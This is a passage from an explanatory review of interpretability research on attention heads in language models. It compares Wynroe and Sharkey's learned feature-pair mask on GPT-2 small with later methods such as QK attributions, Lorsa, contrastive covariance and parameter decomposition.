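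Training the mask removes pairs that are not needed to rebuild the attention pattern, which is some evidence that the surviving pairs matter, but it does not test what they mean. For the date pair, a researcher could set its map entry to zero and check whether attention from months to numbers falls while other attention stays the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests of this type on small artificial networks whose true features are known. Each test switches off a dictionary entry and compares the drop in the matching feature's output with the average change in all the others. Wynroe and Sharkey substituted whole attention patterns into GPT-2 small but reported no such test on a single feature or pair.

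### A dense feature that leads to the first token

The feature map helped explain one of the densest query features, whose top example texts made no sense to Wynroe and Sharkey. They looked up which key features this feature pairs with in the masked map. One of the strongest, which affects several heads, fires only on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token at the start of each text.

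Because attention weights sum to one, a head with nothing useful to do must still attend somewhere. Language models commonly send this spare attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Wynroe and Sharkey proposed that the dense query feature is a flag for "attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token", which effectively turns heads off. This would also explain why the feature is dense, since heads may often need to be off. They suggested that attention to BOS may therefore not depend on bias terms alone.

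Later experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues support part of this reading and correct another part. They edited GPT-2 small in several ways and measured how much attention still went to the first token on 300 short texts:

| Edit to the model | First-token attention that remained |
|---|---|
| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second token's position embedding | 3.0% |
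| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 99.7% |

Without the query biases, only the interaction between the query's content and the key can favour one token over another. The remaining 44.7% is consistent with the suggestion that biases are not the full explanation. However, it could still come from something nearly constant in the residual stream, which would act much like a bias. The experiment also did not involve Wynroe and Sharkey's query feature.

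On the key side, a token attracts attention because of its position, and its identity hardly matters. A key feature that fires only on BOS tokens is therefore probably detecting the first position. If the BOS token always comes first, the feature's top examples cannot show whether it detects the token or its position.

### Training, opaque pairs and scale

Wynroe and Sharkey thought their dictionaries were very likely not optimally trained. They had not searched thoroughly for the best training settings or used resampling, which gives dead features new weights during training so that they can become useful. Better training might change findings such as how often features fire.

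Wynroe and Sharkey offered two explanations for why 80% to 95% of the features died. Attention may depend on surprisingly few properties of the text, or the training may have been at fault. They supported the first explanation by noting that the number of live features stayed much the same when they changed the dictionary size and the learning rate, which usually has a large effect. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, by contrast, 80% of features were live at layer 2 and all of them at layers 6 and 10. Those SAEs were trained with techniques that helped, including a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, but they also had much more to reconstruct. Retraining the transcoders with resampling would be a more direct test.

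The number of live features can be stable even when the features themselves differ between runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one damaged the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. This happened because the SAEs could rebuild a few extremely large activations in many equivalent ways. The problem disappeared in GPT-2 when they used the standard penalty on the size of activations. The square-root penalty in Wynroe and Sharkey's method also depends on size, so their features may be more stable, but they did not report a comparison between runs.

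Wynroe and Sharkey also worried about the density of the features, because features that are often active together interfere more with one another. Their BOS example shows that a dense feature can have a sensible function. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared, which suggests that dense features reflect something in the model and are not just a result of poor training.

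Wynroe and Sharkey report that most of the features they sampled seemed to make sense, but that many features and pairs seemed "extremely opaque". Unlike Kissane and colleagues, who gave a percentage for their attention output SAEs, they do not give one, so it is hard to tell how much of a layer's attention a person could explain with the map.

All the results come from three layers of one small model. Wynroe and Sharkey could not yet confidently estimate from other models how dictionary size would need to grow with model size. Dictionary size matters because the method builds the full map before masking any of it, and the map grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes. With two dictionaries of 16,000 features and 12 heads, the map would need about 3.1 billion entries, 44 times as many as in their experiments. At four bytes per entry, the map would take up 12 gigabytes, and the mask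 another 12.

Deleting dead features before building the map would shrink it at layer 10 from 69 million entries to 1.5 million without changing any attention score. The map's size for larger models would then depend on how many features stay live, and three layers of GPT-2 small are not enough to estimate that number.

### Position and meaning

Another concern, raised by a reader of the post, is that the dictionaries might mix information about a token's position with information about its meaning. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to the residual stream at the start, so both transcoders receive the two kinds of information together. For example, a feature might fire on names only when they appear near the beginning of a text. The dictionary would then need several name features to cover all positions, and each would be harder to interpret than a feature that fires on names anywhere.

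The reader suggested calculating the share of variance in each feature's activation that position explains. A share close to 0% or 100% for every feature would mean the dictionary separates the two kinds of information. Wynroe and Sharkey did not report this calculation. The concern is reasonable because position determines much of what the heads in their examples do, including the attention to the first token and the choice between "Mary" and "John". Sun and colleagues also found dense features in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.

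Another reader pointed out that attention may depend on relative position, the distance between two tokens. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this in the name task. When they swapped in the position signal from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", the model's output barely changed. If each feature in the feature map stands for one absolute position, the rule "attend to the previous token" needs a separate pair of features for every position in the text. The reader proposed training the dictionaries to ignore absolute position and adding a term for relative position to the map.

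## What later methods found about the same problem

Researchers have since tried several other ways to explain where attention heads attend. Their methods differ from Wynroe and Sharkey's in which feature pairs they allow and whether they explain the attention pattern or only the scores used to compute it. They also differ in their causal tests, in which researchers edit the model and check whether its attention or output changes as predicted.

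| Method | Which pairs it considers | What it reproduces or explains | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (2024) | All pairs, most of which training then removes | Attention pattern | Replaced whole patterns, no single pairs |
| QK diagonalization (2025) | Each query feature with one fixed partner | Attention pattern | Removed features and measured the error in the rebuilt pattern |
| QK attributions (2025) | All pairs, sorted by size on one prompt | Attention score | Edited features inside chosen heads |
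| Low-rank sparse attention (2025) | None in training, though users can list pairs afterwards | Output of the attention layer | Removed the outputs of small replacement heads |
| Contrastive covariance (2026) | Directions for one feature that the researcher names | Attention score | Swapped parts of keys between tokens |
| Parameter decomposition (2026) | Pairs of weight components | Output of the whole model | Removed components and pairs |

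These projects used different models and measured different things, so their results don't give a ranking.

### One partner per feature

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their biggest remaining question about attention was why models attend where they do. They were working on an approach called QK diagonalization, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

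The method passes a head's queries and keys through separate encoders. Query feature 1 then interacts only with key feature 1, query feature 2 only with key feature 2, and so on. In the simplest version, the attention score is

$$s = \sum_i f_i \, g_i$$

Every feature has exactly one partner, so there is no feature map to prune. Training minimises the mean squared error between the softmax of these scores and the true attention pattern, and also penalises the activations and their products.

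In this version, each feature is a single number at each token, which Jermyn and colleagues call a rank-one feature. They struggled to match the attention patterns (with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less) while keeping the number of active features well below the head dimension. In almost every variation, they could remove all but roughly a thousand induction features with hardly any change in the error, however many other features there were. Many of these induction features were interpretable and quite specific, such as one for induction on surnames. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on a single head, most of the other features were dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer, about half of the other features raised the attention scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

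Later researchers suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one features might not be enough, and moved on to features with several dimensions on each side. The 2024 method may have the same limitation because its features are also single numbers. Wynroe and Sharkey's map might need a separate feature pair for every token, or group of similar tokens, to describe a head that matches any token with an earlier copy of it.

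However, this result does not refute Wynroe and Sharkey's, because the diagonal rule, which lets each query feature pair with only one key feature, is much stricter. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, they found two query features, one for places where a name is likely and one for titles, that both pair with the same name feature on the key side. A diagonal model would need two copies of the name feature, or one query feature that merges the other two. With 20 active features on each side, a diagonal model also has at most 20 terms contributing to a score, while a full map has up to 400.

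The losses also differ. Suppose a head splits its attention 0.90 to 0.10 between two tokens, and the rebuilt pattern is 0.99 to 0.01. The squared error is the same as for rebuilding an even split as 0.59 to 0.41. But the KL divergence that Wynroe and Sharkey used is 0.144 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, so their training penalizes errors in small weights more heavily. The models differ too, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the weaker result.

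In both projects, a larger dictionary brought little benefit. Extra features did not improve the match in Anthropic's work, and the number of live features in GPT-2 small barely changed with dictionary size.

### Testing feature pairs on single prompts

Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, again allowed every pair of features. They used SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer to split attention scores into contributions from feature pairs, as the Fudan group had done, and called the results QK attributions.

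They combined these with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model answers a particular prompt. Earlier graphs took the attention patterns as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier graph for this prompt showed that the answer came from the first "Sally" token, but not why the model attended to it.

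Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributed to this connection and examined the feature pairs in the heads that contributed most. These heads seemed to combine a rule for attending to any name with a rule for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. The "Sally" token carries information that it names an aunt because other heads had attended from it to the first "Aunt". In those other heads, the main contribution came from a first-name feature on the query side and a feature for titles that precede names on the key side.

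Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the chosen heads used them to compute attention scores. When they removed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to edit about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, which they think is because later heads compensate when others stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed to edit fewer than half as many.

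In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature pairs contributed independently. "Mary" on the query side matched "token after Mary" on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, were weak. A diagonal rule might therefore describe this prompt reasonably well, even if it is too strict in general.

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't match. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

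These tests are stronger evidence about what particular pairs do than anything in the 2024 post, but each applies to a single prompt. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the role they observed for a head on one prompt to be its only role. Wynroe and Sharkey's masked map, by contrast, was meant to hold across ordinary text.

Like the Fudan group's expansions, QK attributions explain attention scores but not the competition between tokens that softmax creates. Kamath and colleagues can calculate contributions for all the tokens, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones mattered in that competition. Wynroe and Sharkey train on the attention pattern, so their method accounts for the competition directly, at least when selecting which pairs to keep.

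Kamath and colleagues describe Wynroe and Sharkey's method as training SAEs to make QK attributions sparse, using a learned mask with a sparsity penalty. This description merges two separate steps, training the transcoders and then training the mask.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with many small heads meant to be easier to understand. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained about 6,000 such heads for each layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 ordinary heads per layer. Only 64 of the small heads are active at a token, and each can write in only one direction.

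He and colleagues wanted the part of each head that determines where it attends to be one-dimensional too. But performance fell sharply as they reduced its dimension, so they kept all 64 dimensions and had groups of 64 heads share query and key weights, leaving 96 different QK circuits per layer. Like Anthropic's trouble with rank-one features, this result suggests that a simple description of where a head attends may need several dimensions. He and colleagues mention induction as a possible example, since it involves many features of the form "the previous token is X".

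Lorsa was trained to reproduce the attention layer's output, so its attention patterns need not match the original ones. A feature pair that explains a Lorsa head is therefore only indirect evidence about the model's own heads. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, as were most features in the 2024 dictionaries.

In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the public interpretability platform Neuronpedia could include Lorsa heads in circuit graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head in a graph, users can see which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention.

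### Finding a feature that the researcher names

Lee and colleagues avoid training a dictionary altogether. Their method, contrastive covariance, starts with a property that a researcher suspects a head uses, such as whether an item belongs to the category in a question. The researcher collects queries together with keys that match them on this property and keys that do not, while keeping everything else the same. The method averages the product $qk^T$ over each set and takes the difference:

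$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

For example, let every query be $(z, 1)$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 equally often and stands for the property. Matching keys are $(z, 1)$ and the others are $(-z, 1)$. The averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

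The second coordinate cancels out because it is unrelated to the property. In a real head, a standard matrix factorisation of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the property in queries and in keys, and the number of dimensions the property takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with two known features. It recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both features. When there was too little room, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

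They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, a language model from Meta. Some of its heads pick out items of a requested category from a list, and five categories, including fruits and animals, each took up one dimension. Swapping the category part of two items' keys moved attention from one item to the other, and moved much more of it than swapping a random part of the same size. The category swap did not move all the attention, so these heads must also use something else.

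Another experiment used prompts that describe objects in lettered boxes and include a question about which box holds the jam. Some heads find the box partly from the order in which the objects appeared and partly from the word "jam" itself. The information about order took up two or three dimensions, and the information about the word took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping either one alone moved less of it.

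These tests cover many prompts and edit the head's actual keys. But the method can find only what the researcher thought to look for, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a property people define may not be the unit the model uses. A trained dictionary can contain features nobody expected, such as Wynroe and Sharkey's dense feature that pairs with the start of the text. Researchers could use a dictionary to find candidate features and contrastive covariance to test them.

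Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

### Sharkey's move to parameter decomposition

In June 2025, Sharkey published *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a written version of a talk at Google DeepMind. Sharkey argued that interpretability research based on sparse dictionaries was in crisis because it had accumulated problems that were unsolved or only partly solved. One was the lack of a clear account of what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads. Sharkey listed the 2024 paper with Wynroe as one of four partial solutions to this problem, and wrote that these solutions did not cohere with each other or did not address the field's other problems. Sharkey did not dispute the paper's results on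 GPT-2 small.

Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, as a possible way forward. A mechanism spread over several heads would then be a single component with weights in all of them. Sharkey cautioned that existing methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show this worked in practice.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Sharkey coauthored, applies a new version of parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents that each read one direction from the input and write one direction to the output. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training removes the others, wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and aims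 to keep the model's output close to the original despite these removals.

Splitting the query and key weights in this way also splits the QK circuit into pairs. For head $h$,

$$(W_Q^h)^T W_K^h = \sum_c \sum_{c'} v_{Q,c} \, \big(u_{Q,c}^h \cdot u_{K,c'}^h\big) \, v_{K,c'}^T$$

The vectors $v$ read from the residual stream, and the vectors $u$ write to the head's queries and keys. The number in brackets corresponds to an entry in Wynroe and Sharkey's feature map, but it also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because this model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. The decomposition can therefore represent relative position, which a reader of the 2024 post had wanted to add to the map.

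Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1 (the second layer), which had 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, giving 720 possible pairs per head. Wynroe and Sharkey's masked maps kept about 2,100 to 4,250 entries per head, though in a larger model.

The largest query subcomponent was needed on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. The pair has its largest weights in head 1, which attends to the previous token more than any other head does, but it has the same effect in several other heads in the layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

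This test does not isolate the pair, because the same query subcomponent also works with other key subcomponents. With one for punctuation and line breaks, for example, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also ran the kind of single-pair test that the 2024 post lacked. They subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores in example prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads that had attended to them.

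They also found a more selective query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with key subcomponents for words like "it" and "there", mostly in one head. The query subcomponent responds strongly to most such verbs, but it is generally necessary only when one of those words comes before the verb, as in "there is", so its response alone doesn't show whether it affects attention. The pair for "it" also sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

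Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as giving perhaps the first satisfying decomposition of computations in attention layers, and cite the 2024 post among earlier attempts that fell short. They compared their method with transcoders but not with Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries, so they judged it to be an improvement on the 2024 work without measuring this.

Some subcomponents that the decomposition marks as unneeded can still matter a great deal in combination. An adversarial search for harmful combinations of subcomponents marked as unneeded changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that the decomposition of layer 1 is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often. All three of their main attention examples come from that layer.

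Wynroe and Sharkey planned to extend their method to more models and to the OV circuit, but neither appears to have published an extension.
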